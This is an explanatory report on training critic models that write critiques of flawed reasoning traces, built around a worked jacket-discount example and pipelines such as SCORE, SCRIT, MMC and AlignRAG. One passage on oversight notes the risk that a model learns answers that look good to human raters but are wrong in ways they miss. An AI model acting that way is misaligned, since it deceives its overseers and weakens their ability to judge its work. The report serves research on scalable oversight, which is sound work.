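# Training critic models by comparing correct and incorrect reasoning

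## What a critic model does and why it is hard to train

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem and a worked solution, then writes out what is wrong with the solution. The solution usually comes from another language model. Current models handle hard questions by writing intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps make up a *reasoning trace* (some papers prefer "rationale"). The model that produced the trace is the *actor*. In many set-ups, the actor then uses the critique to revise its solution.

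Critics begin as general-purpose language models, which researchers mostly train by supervised fine-tuning. They assemble examples that each pair an input (a problem and a faulty trace) with a target (a good critique of that trace), then adjust the model's weights so that it gives the target a higher probability, one word-piece at a time, given the input. The procedure doesn't check whether the targets are true, and a model trained on vague critiques will write vague critiques. Most of the difficulty is therefore in getting good examples.

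One way to create training examples for a critic is to compare solutions. A language model called the *annotator* receives a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, finds where they differ and explains why the incorrect one fails. Researchers discard the explanations that fail some test and fine-tune the critic on the rest. The critic sees only the problem and the incorrect solution, without the correct one (the *reference solution*), because in real use nobody has the answer yet. A critique that the annotator writes with the reference solution in view is a *contrastive critique*, and one written without it is a *direct critique*.

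### The jacket problem

A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before? Suppose three attempts at the problem all restate these facts in step 1 and then continue as follows.

- Trace A. Step 2: the sale price is 80 per cent of the original price p, so 0.8p = 80. Step 3: p = 100.
- Trace B. Step 2: 20 per cent of 80 is 16. Step 3: so the original price was 80 + 16 = 96.
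- Trace C. Step 2: 80 is four fifths of the original price, so one fifth is 20. Step 3: the original price was 100.

Traces A and C are right and trace B is wrong, since 20 per cent off 96 dollars leaves 76.80. B's error is a little hard to locate. If the *first error* is the earliest step that is false or does not follow, it is step 3, which treats the 16 dollars as the discount. Step 2 is a true statement about the number 80, but it already takes 20 per cent of the wrong number.

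A scoring model, also called a verifier or reward model, would output a number for each trace, perhaps 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Some scoring models output a number for each step. These scores are enough to pick A over B, but they don't show what the actor should change, and a person who doubts the 0.1 can check it only by redoing the problem. A written critique contains a claim about a specific part of the trace, and a reader can check that claim on its own.

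Critiques can fail in ways that scores cannot, though. Four possible critiques of trace B:

1. "This solution misunderstands percentages. Check the calculation again."
2. "Step 2 has an arithmetic slip: 20 per cent of 80 is 18."
3. "The original price was 100 dollars, not 96."
4. "Step 3 adds back 16 dollars as if that were the discount. The shop took 20 per cent off the original price, but step 2 takes 20 per cent of the sale price. Test it: 20 per cent off 96 leaves 76.80, not 80."

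Critique 1 is true but so vague that it would fit thousands of other wrong solutions equally well. Critique 2 is very specific, but it is false, and an actor that followed it would get 98. Critique 4 is both specific and accurate. It identifies the faulty step and explains the error, but still leaves the actor to work out the price.

Critique 3 is true, and an actor that reads it will almost certainly give the right answer next time, but it contains nothing about the reasoning. This is called *answer leakage*. The critique gives away the answer, and the actor only has to copy it. *MMC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Critic-V, an earlier critic for questions about images, often put the correct answer straight into its feedback. Leakage is hard to avoid, even for people who are looking out for it. In one example, the question was where a function's maximum lies, and a critique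 that *MMC* presents as good states that it lies at x = 3, not x = 2.

### Overseeing work that people cannot easily check

Companies train their models partly on human judgements of the models' outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works only as well as the humans judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes the risk that, if raters do not check carefully, a model can learn to give answers that look good to them but are wrong in ways they systematically miss. A critic might point the raters to the flaws. This proposal depends on critiques being easier to check than whole answers, which seems plausible in the jacket problem. It takes some thought to see why trace B fails, but only one multiplication to confirm that 20 per cent off 96 does not leave 80.

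*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference by having one model, gpt-oss-120b, judge both whole solutions in research-level mathematics and single proposed errors in those solutions. The model's AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The two tasks use different sets of cases, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large and in the direction the assumption predicts. The gap already matters in practice because AI systems produce candidate proofs faster than experts can read them. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and it found mistakes in every one.

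In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained critic models for a simpler task. They asked models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, paid people to critique the summaries, and fine-tuned models on those critiques. Labellers then looked for flaws in new summaries, either with the help of eight model-written critiques or without them. Labellers with help found about 50 per cent more flaws. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted, which labellers found 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. To check whether people were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the labellers who had written the misleading summaries judged the critiques. They rated 71 per cent valid with help and 73 per cent without, so the extra critiques were mostly real.

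They also compared how well models could score whether a summary was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. The models were better at scoring, and the team found no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models. A score may therefore carry information that the same model's critique leaves out, so the choice between scores and written critiques is less one-sided than the jacket problem suggests.

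In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a critic without any human-written critiques. They took correct intermediate steps from existing datasets and corrupted them automatically, for instance by swapping an operator in an equation. Since they knew what they had changed, they could use a template to produce a critique such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect." They preferred written critiques to numerical scores because, they argued, nobody knows how to define a single number that captures different kinds of reasoning error, and such a number gives the actor little to learn from. Critiques made this way are accurate by construction and identify where the error is. But they cover only the kinds of error listed beforehand, which for arithmetic problems were wrong numbers, wrong operators and missing operators. None of the templates for these errors would explain the mistake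 in Trace B, which comes from misreading what the 20 per cent refers to.

In 2024 OpenAI trained another critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each bug as though they had caught it in a code review. They then rated several critiques of the same program, and the critic was trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques they would rate highly. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, the same fault as in critique 2, and these reports could mislead a tired reviewer. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

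### Why good examples are scarce

McAleese and colleagues also found that human contractors needed around fifty minutes per critique, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up. One of the critics trained by comparison learned from 170,000 examples. At fifty minutes each, writing that many critiques would take about 142,000 hours, or about seventy years of full-time work for one person. School mathematics takes less time to critique than code, so this figure gives only a sense of scale. The contractors also missed many of the inserted bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments than the models did, and secondarily because they lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries.

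Harder material takes longer to annotate. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 model-written solutions to problems from recent mathematics olympiads and similar contests, and had specialists mark each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. This took over 500 hours, or two and a half hours per solution, and a mark contains much less information than a critique. Scoring models avoid most of this work, because a program can label trace B as wrong just by comparing 96 with 100. There is no check this simple for a critique such as "step 3 adds back 16 dollars as if that were the discount".

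A language model can write the critiques instead, but models asked for a direct critique often approve wrong solutions. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this *rubber-stamping*: the model endorses faulty steps without really checking them. A rubber-stamping critique of trace B might read: "Step 2 correctly computes 20 per cent of 80. Step 3 correctly adds this to the sale price. The answer is correct." Both calculations are right, but they answer a different question, which a line-by-line check can miss.

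The benchmark from Pandit and colleagues measures the share of correct steps that a model accepts and the share of incorrect steps that it catches. It reports the average of the two rates and their harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either rate is low. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, had an average of 54.3 per cent and a harmonic mean of 18.4, which imply rates of roughly 98 and 10 per cent. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct, so the 98 must be the share of correct steps accepted, which means Llama missed about nine in ten errors. GPT-5, the best performer at the time, scored around 86 on both measures. Rubber-stamping is therefore not inherent to language models, and seems to occur when a problem is hard for the model checking it.

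That boundary keeps moving, and newer studies still run into it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested model judges on 21 research-level proofs. The baseline judges missed the flawed statements in the 10 invalid proofs and raised false alarms on valid ones, objecting to ordinary notation or to logical gaps that did not exist. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but because the judges made both kinds of error, simply making them more suspicious would have made the false alarms worse. Some of the weakness may come from the prompts. In competition-level mathematics, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than the leading ones, though up to 25 per cent less consistent from one attempt to the next, and that better prompts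 brought some of them level.

Another way to help the annotator is to show it a correct solution. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) reports early trials in which small models found it easier to write critiques when given a correct solution as a hint, since they only had to compare the steps that differed. An annotator that sees traces A and B together would find it hard to approve both, because A ends in 100 and B in 96. The line 0.8p = 80 in A also points fairly directly to B's mistake, which was to take 20 per cent of the wrong amount.

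Showing the annotator a reference solution also has drawbacks. An annotator that sees the answer 100 can write critique 3 with no effort. It can also mistake a difference for an error. Trace C differs from trace A as early as step 2, yet it contains no error. Prompt-writers try to limit the reference solution's influence. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), the critic's prompt puts the faulty solution before the correct one and requires every quotation to come word for word from the faulty one.

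### Four pipelines

Four systems that train critics on contrastive critiques recur in this report. SCORE, by Zhang and colleagues, trains small models to write a critique and a corrected solution in one go. Tang and colleagues built SCRIT to test whether a large model could improve its own critiques without help from people or a stronger model. The critic in MMC, by Liu and colleagues, handles questions about images and produces a score as well as a critique. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced AlignRAG in *ALIGNRAG* for question answering over retrieved documents, where a trace can go wrong by straying from the evidence.

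None of the four methods needs an annotator much stronger than the future critic, although AlignRAG has a variant that uses one. Any advantage the annotator has over a direct critic must therefore come mostly from the reference solution. The methods differ more in how they filter critiques. Two use a *revision filter*, which keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct revised solution.

| Pipeline | Domain | Source of pairs | Annotator | Filter | Model trained |
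|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE, 2024 (Zhang and colleagues) | School mathematics; common-sense questions | Ten samples per question from one model, wrong ones matched with right ones | The same model: LLaMA-2-13B-chat or Gemma-7B-it | Format rules, then a revision filter | The same model |
| SCRIT, 2025 (Tang and colleagues) | Mathematics, from school to olympiad level | Solutions from seven models | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | The same model must judge the critique's own correction to be right | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
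| MMC, 2025 (Liu and colleagues) | Questions about images, charts and mathematics | Branches of a search tree that part after a shared step | The actor: Qwen2-VL-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Revision filter: at least 3 of 10 revisions right | Qwen2-VL-7B with an added scoring part |
| AlignRAG, 2025 (Wei and colleagues) | Questions over retrieved documents | A stronger model's response against a weaker one's | LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct; Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in a variant | None reported | LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct |

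## Collecting pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning

A contrastive critique needs two traces for the same problem and a reliable way to tell which is better. In mathematics, researchers usually compare final answers, which takes almost no effort once there is an answer key. They can also insert errors into a correct trace, pair a trace from a strong model with one from a weak model, or reuse pairs of responses that people have already ranked. The source of a pair strongly affects what an annotator can truthfully write about it.

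### Sampling solutions and checking the answers

For SCORE, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each training question from the small model they wanted to train. They graded each solution only by its final answer and paired every wrong solution with every right one, so a question with three right solutions and seven wrong ones gave 21 pairs. Because this produces many pairs, they collected only one critique per pair. On GSM8K, a dataset of school word problems, LLaMA-2-13B-chat generated 56,843 raw critiques and Gemma-7B-it generated 52,669. The main resource the method requires is computing time, which the paper lists as a limitation.

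If the model gets k of its ten solutions right, the question gives k × (10 − k) pairs. A question gives no pairs if all ten solutions are right or all ten are wrong, and few pairs if nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, the average number of pairs is 90p(1 − p).

| Attempts the model gets right | Chance of at least one pair | Average number of pairs |
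|---|---|---|
| 1 or 99 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.9 |
| 10 or 90 per cent | 65 per cent | 8.1 |
| 30 or 70 per cent | 97 per cent | 18.9 |
| 50 per cent | over 99 per cent | 22.5 |

A question that the actor solves half the time gives about 25 times as many pairs as one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Losing the hardest questions is worse than losing the easiest, because a critic is most useful where the actor usually fails, while the easiest questions produce few mistakes to explain and losing them probably does little harm.

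For SCRIT, Tang and colleagues reduced this loss by sampling from seven models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. They began with 452,000 problems from NuminaMath, which ranges from elementary to competition mathematics, and took one solution per problem from each model. They dropped a problem only if all seven solutions were correct or all seven were wrong. They also capped each model's contribution at 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong solutions. This left 665,000 "problem-solution pairs", half of them with correct solutions. Each pair is a problem and a single solution to it, and the reference solution is added later.

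Seven models can supply at most 700,000 solutions under that cap, so the cap must have limited the dataset more than any shortage of suitable problems did. Roughly four in five of the 3.2 million solutions went unused. In return, each model contributed about as many right solutions as wrong ones, so recognising a model's style is little help in judging whether its solution is right.

About half of the solutions that SCRIT's annotator critiques are correct. For each of these, Tang and colleagues chose the reference at random from the other correct solutions to the same problem, and the annotator should conclude that nothing is wrong. In the jacket problem, this would mean comparing trace C with trace A and explaining that "one fifth is 20" is as good as 0.8p = 80. A critic trained only on critiques of wrong solutions would probably find a fault every time.

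SCORE has no such pairs. Its prompt tells the annotator that the first solution contains errors, and when the system is in use, a separate verifier decides which solutions need correcting. If the verifier rejects a correct solution, it goes to a model trained only to find faults.

Both methods also assume that a right answer means sound reasoning. Here is a fourth attempt at the jacket problem:

- Trace D. Step 2: the discount is 20, so the original price was 80 + 20. Step 3: the original price was 100.

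Trace D confuses 20 per cent with 20 dollars and gets the right answer by luck. With a sale price of 60 dollars, the same reasoning would give 80 instead of 75. But an answer check marks trace D as correct, so the trace can become the reference for trace B. An annotator who sees that trace D adds 20 and trace B adds 16 might write that B should have added 20 "because the discount is 20". An actor that followed this advice would get the correct answer, 100, so a revision filter would keep the critique. If trace D is instead used in a pair of solutions marked correct, the critic learns to approve its faulty reasoning.

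Flawed reasoning is likely to reach the correct answer more often in multiple-choice questions, which SCORE also uses. The checking program can also mark a correct solution wrong. If it doesn't treat 10,000 cents as equal to 100 dollars, for example, the annotator has to find an error in a solution that has none.

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, tried to remove traces like D. Their pipeline, AutoMathCritique, has GPT-4o check each step of every solution that reaches the right answer. It discards the solution if GPT-4o rejects any step, even if the rejection is mistaken. Bad reasoning that GPT-4o misses stays in the data, and there would be much of it if GPT-4o approved steps without properly checking them.

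Even with perfect labels, some wrong solutions are more worth explaining than others. A critic learns less from a slip that a model makes once in a thousand attempts than from a misreading it tends to make. *Learning from Contrasts* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CRPS, which uses a search program to tell these apart. The program builds solutions step by step and visits partial solutions more often if they look promising. CRPS then picks wrong solutions with probability proportional to their visits, because a heavily visited wrong solution probably contains a mistake that the model is prone to. If three wrong solutions received 60, 30 and 10 visits, CRPS would pick them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

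How the pairs are chosen seems to matter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 CRPS examples averaged 50.4 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3 when the contrasts were chosen at random and 47.5 when there was no wrong solution to compare against. Most of the benefit of comparison came from picking the right mistakes. This is only indirect evidence for critics, though, because CRPS trains a model to solve problems. The model learns from new solutions that gpt-5-mini, a stronger model, writes after comparing the old ones.

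CRPS makes two other choices that would be risky for a critic. It takes the shortest correct solution as its reference, but a solution can be short because it skips the reasoning, as trace D does. It also treats longer correct solutions as inferior examples, which may help a solver be concise but might teach a critic to object to sound work for being long.

### Inserting errors into correct solutions

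Researchers who insert a mistake into a solution know where it is, whereas an annotator has to find the mistake in a sampled solution with a wrong answer. Inserting errors also helps when the actor is too good to make many itself. Xi and colleagues used Llama3-8B, which already solved most of their training problems, so plain sampling took many attempts to produce wrong solutions.

They therefore added two methods. In one, they took a correct solution, kept everything before a chosen step, and had the model continue from there at a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. If the new solution was still correct, they chose another step and raised the temperature further. In the other, they gave the model a list of common reasoning errors with examples, told it to insert one into a correct solution, and had it continue to a final answer. They allowed up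 to 16 attempts.

The three methods give the annotator different amounts of help. For a plainly sampled solution, it gets only a reference solution. For one that goes wrong at high temperature, it also gets the likely starting point of the error. For an inserted mistake, it gets the exact location and a description, so it has little left to do but write the explanation. The resulting dataset has 76,321 critiques, about half for GSM8K and half for harder competition problems.

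The high-temperature solutions are a compromise because the model makes the mistake itself but might rarely make it at normal settings. The location of the mistake is also less certain than it looks, since the new continuation may start with a harmless change of method, as trace C does, and go wrong two steps later.

The simplest inserted errors are the swapped operators and numbers that Paul and colleagues used for arithmetic in REFINER. Their two other tasks each needed a new list of errors. In artificial logic puzzles, a step could apply an invalid rule, fail to connect a fact to a rule, or leave out a piece of implicit knowledge. In the third task, a model had to state the moral norm that applied to a short story, and a wrong answer could contradict the correct norm or miss its point. The template for this task included a hint made of verb phrases from the correct norm, so the training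 data leaked part of the answer. Paul and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 produce wrong steps, which avoids writing rules by hand, but they trained their critic on the rule-based ones.

An automatic change does not always produce an error. Replacing 2 + 2 with 2 × 2 swaps the operator and leaves the result true. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, rule out such cases by working in formal logic, where a program called a prover can check each step. The procedure runs as follows:

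1. Build a correct chain of steps and verify each one with the prover.
2. Pick a step and corrupt it with an error that suits its rule. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true. The corrupted step concludes that it is false.
3. Ask the prover whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, and reject the example if it does.
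4. Recompute all later steps as though the corrupted conclusion were true.
5. Translate both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background story.

Errors of direction or order may leave the conclusion true, so a separate check replaces the one in step 3 for them. Recomputing the later steps makes the faulty chain look more like a real one, because real mistakes also carry into later steps, as in trace B.

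This method can also supply faulty reasoning chains that answer checking would mark as correct. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the faulty chain relies on a fact before establishing it but reaches the same true conclusion as the correct chain. Sampling pipelines could use examples like this to teach a critic to reject trace D.

The weakness of Chi and Wang's 20,000 training examples is their narrow range of errors. Three of the 11 kinds make up 54 per cent of the total, and all three involve confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the mistakes that language models make in open-ended reasoning. They also count a repeated step as an error, even if it is true and follows from the earlier ones, so a critic that learned this would flag harmless repetition.

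These artificial mistakes can be hard to spot. GPT-5 found the first error in only 57.5 per cent of 100 test chains. But training on them helped only weakly with real mistakes. Chi and Wang trained a model to score steps, without writing critiques, and tested it on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. Its F1 score, which is high only when a model both finds the errors and accepts the correct solutions, rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. It is hard to say how much the artificial errors contributed to this low score, because the model was also trained on logic and tested on mathematics. Tang and colleagues also tried inserting errors, but preferred comparing correct and incorrect reasoning.

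### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Checking answers and inserting errors both require knowing what counts as a correct solution, which is harder to define when a response must also follow retrieved documents. For AlignRAG, Wei and colleagues treated the response from LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct as the better one and the response from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model about one-sixteenth the size, as the worse one. This method needs only two responses per question and, unlike sampling, produces a pair for every question, however easy or hard.

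The quality of the documents also affects what a good response looks like, so Wei and colleagues varied it deliberately. They graded the documents for relevance (whether they concern the question), helpfulness (whether they contain the answer) and completeness (whether together they support all the reasoning needed). From each of five question-answering datasets they took 2,000 questions:

- 200 with documents retrieved for unrelated questions.
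- 400 with relevant documents that did not contain the answer.
- 1,400 with documents that contained part or all of the answer. These ranged from questions with one useful document to questions with five.

The critic's training data thus includes cases where the evidence is missing as well as cases where it is plentiful. But the published algorithm labels the responses by which model wrote them and doesn't check either against the right answer. When LLaMA3.1-8B answered questions from these datasets with retrieved documents, it was right 57.7 per cent of the time on average. If it did about as well on the training questions, roughly four in ten of the reference responses were wrong. In 600 of every 2,000 cases the documents did not contain the answer, so either model would have needed to rely on its own memory to respond correctly. On easy questions the small model may have been right too,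 but the annotator still had to criticise its response.

The critic might also learn to recognise and criticise a style of writing without learning to find errors. Every response it learns to criticise comes from the same small model, which probably writes shorter or clumsier text than the large one. SCORE mostly avoids this problem because one model writes both solutions, and SCRIT because each of its models supplies right and wrong solutions in similar numbers. AlignRAG has neither safeguard, and its reference responses, critiques and critic all come from LLaMA3.1-8B, so the critic could also end up treating that model's way of writing as the standard.

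Some of AlignRAG's results count against the objection. The critic helped all three of the larger actors that Wei and colleagues paired it with. With Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy was 59.2 per cent without critiques, 60.7 when the actor critiqued itself and 62.8 with the trained critic. A critic that could only recognise the 0.5-billion-parameter model's style should have been little help to a model 28 times larger.

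Wei and colleagues also trained one critic on critiques of the weak responses alone, and another on critiques that drew on both the weak and strong responses. The second critic was more useful. They credit the comparison between weak and strong responses with raising average accuracy from 49.6 to 52.9 per cent when Qwen2.5-7B was the actor. Both critics could have learned the weak model's style from its responses, so that shortcut does not explain the difference between them.

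Neither result is conclusive. A critic that told every actor to reread the documents and answer more fully might also raise accuracy. And an annotator that compares a fluent response with a clumsy one may mention the difference in fluency in its critique. A better test would give the critic correct responses from the weak model and wrong responses from the strong one, and count how often it objected to each. Testing it on new pairs from the same two models would not be enough. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained a different kind of critic, which distinguishes a model's real reasoning from imitations, and found that a version smaller than the imitating model learned shortcuts but scored well on held-out pairs.

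### Using preferences when there is no right answer

For many requests, such as advice or a rewritten email, there is no answer key at all. There are, however, large datasets in which someone has chosen the better of two responses, usually without giving a reason. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a language model supply the reasons. They showed it the request and both responses, told it which response had won, and asked why. They then trained models to write better responses, using the explanations as extra training text. The mathematics behind their method splits the probability of a verdict and its explanation into two factors:

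p(verdict, explanation | request) = p(verdict | request) × p(explanation | request, verdict)

The second factor shows the risk, because the explanation depends on the verdict. The model generates reasons for a decision someone else has already made, without access to the actual reasons. In one of the two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs, the winning responses were shorter on average than the losing ones (784 characters against 978). In the other, UltraFeedback, they were longer (1,305 against 1,124). A model can plausibly attribute a short response's win to concision and a long response's win to thoroughness.

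In mathematics, an annotator could catch a wrong verdict by checking a result such as the sale price in the jacket problem, but there is no equivalent test for preferences.

The explanations still carried useful information. Ordinary preference training needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a win rate of around 60 per cent against the starting model, while training with explanations needed 3,000. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1 per cent of comparisons with the model trained on the original explanations. When they reversed the explanations' meaning, it won 10 per cent. Explanations must therefore be relevant and support the correct verdict. But neither test covers made-up explanations that meet both conditions, which are the kind this method is most likely to produce.

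The same experiments compared general explanations, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and conciseness, with detailed ones that referred to particular parts of the responses. Models learned faster from the general ones. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons transfer more easily because they recur across many examples. This is a problem for training critics, whose explanations need to be specific, though not for teaching a model to write better responses.

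One way to avoid invented reasons is to have models critique responses without knowing which one people preferred. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, where language models critiqued each response separately. They then trained a reward model to predict the preference from the responses and their critiques. They estimated that one high-quality critique was equivalent to about 40 ordinary preference pairs.

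An annotator that isn't given the verdict cannot tailor its reasons to fit, but it also has no reference to help it, so the quality of its direct critiques depends on its own ability. For a reward model built on LLaMA2-7B, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning and coding tasks from 54.5 to 75.0 per cent, while critiques from LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1. A reward model built on the more capable Command R scored 90.3 per cent on these tasks without critiques, and even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered that to 87.1.

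## Finding the step where two solutions part

Traces A and B in the jacket problem have three steps each, so an annotator can compare them quickly. Solutions to harder problems may have dozens of steps, and two such solutions will differ in wording, order and length almost everywhere. Most of these differences are unrelated to the mistake. Liu and colleagues, who built MMC, argue that comparing whole traces requires a strong annotator, often GPT-4o, and still tends to miss errors confined to one step.

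Preferences between whole answers have a similar problem, according to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026). A wrong solution can share a long correct opening with a right one, and a verdict on the entire answer doesn't separate the good steps from the bad. The paper's method, SFS-DPO, pairs a correct opening with two possible next steps, one right and one wrong. In one version, GPT-4o explains what is wrong with the wrong step. The 8,416 examples come from an earlier dataset whose makers had already located the errors, but a pipeline that starts from raw solutions has to locate them itself.

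### Growing solutions as a tree

In MMC the actor writes its solutions as branches of a tree, so a program can look up exactly which text two solutions share. The technique is Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the question. Every other node adds one step of at most 30 tokens (word-pieces), or about 20 English words, and the route from the root to a node spells out a partial solution. The search repeats four operations:

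1. Selection: starting at the root, move to the child with the highest value, and continue until reaching a node that has no children.
2. Expansion: have the actor write n possible next steps from there, and add each one as a new node.
3. Simulation: have the actor finish the solution m times from each new node, and compare every final answer with the known one.
4. Backpropagation: add each new node's value to a running average at every node above it.

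The search stops when the selected node ends the solution or reaches a length limit. The value of a new node s is the share of its completions that reach the right answer:

V(s) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

Here each of c₁ to cₘ is 1 if the corresponding completion is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the value of a node higher up is already an average of N values, its new average is (N × V_old + V(s)) / (N + 1). *MM-PRM* (2025) traces this way of valuing a step to research on scoring models. Math-Shepherd treated a step as reliable if completions from it often succeeded, and OmegaPRM later added the tree.

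Liu and colleagues don't give values for n or m, so this example uses n = 3 and m = 4 for the jacket problem. Suppose the node for step 1, which restates the facts, starts with a value of 0.5. The actor then writes the second steps of traces A, B and C.

| New node | Right answers in four completions | Value | Average at step 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.8p = 80 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.750 |
| B: 20 per cent of 80 is 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.583 |
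| C: one fifth is 20 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The search moves to A's node, which has the highest value, and the actor writes three more steps. Suppose one is "p = 100" and another is "p = 80 × 0.8 = 64". The second completes a new wrong solution, trace E.

The correct path that the search finally selects becomes the reference. For each wrong path, a program finds the *last common ancestor*, the deepest node shared by that path and the reference. If trace A is the reference, the last common ancestor is step 2 for trace E and step 1 for trace B. The annotator's prompt splits both solutions at that node and states that the first parts match and that the reference has the better second part. For trace E, the annotator only has to compare "p = 100" with "p = 64".

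This is why Liu and colleagues think a 7-billion-parameter actor can annotate its own mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments add and remove other parts of the system and never compare local with whole-trace annotation. The benefit of local annotation is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the rest of MMC.

The common ancestor of two solutions depends more on their wording than on their reasoning. "0.8p = 80" and "80 is 0.8 of p" would be separate nodes, and a 30-token limit can cut a sentence in half. Two solutions may therefore still agree in substance for several steps after the tree has split them.

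### How far off a node's value can be

With four completions, the estimate for a node can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the true chance of success from the node is v and the m completions are independent, the standard error of the estimate is √(v(1 − v)/m). With v = 0.5 and m = 4 this is 0.25, so an estimate of 0.25 or 0.75 would be common. In the example, trace A's second step scored 1.00, yet one of the next three steps went wrong. A node with a true value of 0.8 would score 1.00 about 41 per cent of the time.

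Rankings are unreliable too. Suppose two sibling nodes have true values of 0.6 and 0.4. With four completions each, the worse node scores higher 17 per cent of the time and ties 23 per cent of the time. MMC's selection rule picks the node with the higher estimate, so an unlucky sample can keep the search away from a good branch. CRPS, from a different group of Liu and colleagues, uses a standard rule that also favours less-explored branches.

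More completions would reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used eight completions for each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,040 GPU-hours on A100s. Eight completions leave a standard error of up to 0.18. Reducing that maximum to 0.05 would take 100 completions per step, or roughly 12 times the computing.

Researchers have proposed several ways to get more from the same budget. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) criticises pipelines that use the same sampling scheme for every problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) replaces the simple count with an estimate based on the probability the model assigns to each completion. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) accepts that the count is noisy, since repeating the same procedure could give a different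 one, and recommends training on "three successes out of four" instead of treating 0.75 as the true value.

These corrections matter most for scoring models, which learn from the values directly. In MMC, the values only guide the search. MMC uses the final answers to decide which paths are correct and the structure of the tree to find where they split. A bad estimate may therefore lead to a worse choice of reference, but it can't make MMC misidentify the common ancestor.

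### Matching steps by meaning

Looking up a common ancestor works only if both solutions come from the same tree. SCORE and SCRIT sample whole solutions separately, and these may have no text in common. Matching steps by number doesn't work either, because if trace A spread its equation over two steps, every later step would be off by one.

CRPS aligns solutions by meaning, even though its solutions come from a search tree. Liu and colleagues give gpt-5-mini, which they call the analyst, the problem and both solutions, and use it to find the first step where the wrong solution's reasoning differs in substance from the right one's. It returns the step's number, a description of what each solution does there, an explanation of the difference and a comparison of the two overall strategies.

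A program first divides the solutions into steps at line breaks, at words such as "Therefore" and "Hence", and at explicit numbering such as "Step 1". It never splits a formula, and it limits each step to 256 tokens. With these steps, the analyst found the divergence point 92 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when each sentence counted as a step.

The paper attributes both figures to "preliminary studies" without describing the method. It does not report the number of test pairs, who decided where the solutions really diverged, or whether an answer one step out counted as correct. Part of the gap between the figures could also come from the number of options, since a solution with eight steps might contain 20 sentences, and picking the right one from 20 is harder than from eight. The 92 per cent may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence that analysts in other pipelines can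 do as well.

In *SPARE* (2025), a model can match a step with several steps of the reference solution, or judge it together with its neighbours, before deciding whether it is correct. The aim is to avoid penalising a valid solution for taking another route. The method depends on a good reference, and the paper tests it only with existing clean ones.

### Why the first difference may not be an error

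Traces B and C depart from trace A at step 2, but that step is correct in both. C has no errors, and B has none until step 3. In traces D and E, the first error occurs at the divergence point.

Two solutions can also diverge after the first error. A model may misread a problem, continue for a while, and then correct the mistake. If another attempt shares the misreading and never corrects it, their common ancestor comes after the misreading. The annotator's prompt in MMC would then present a faulty opening as the part that matches the reference.

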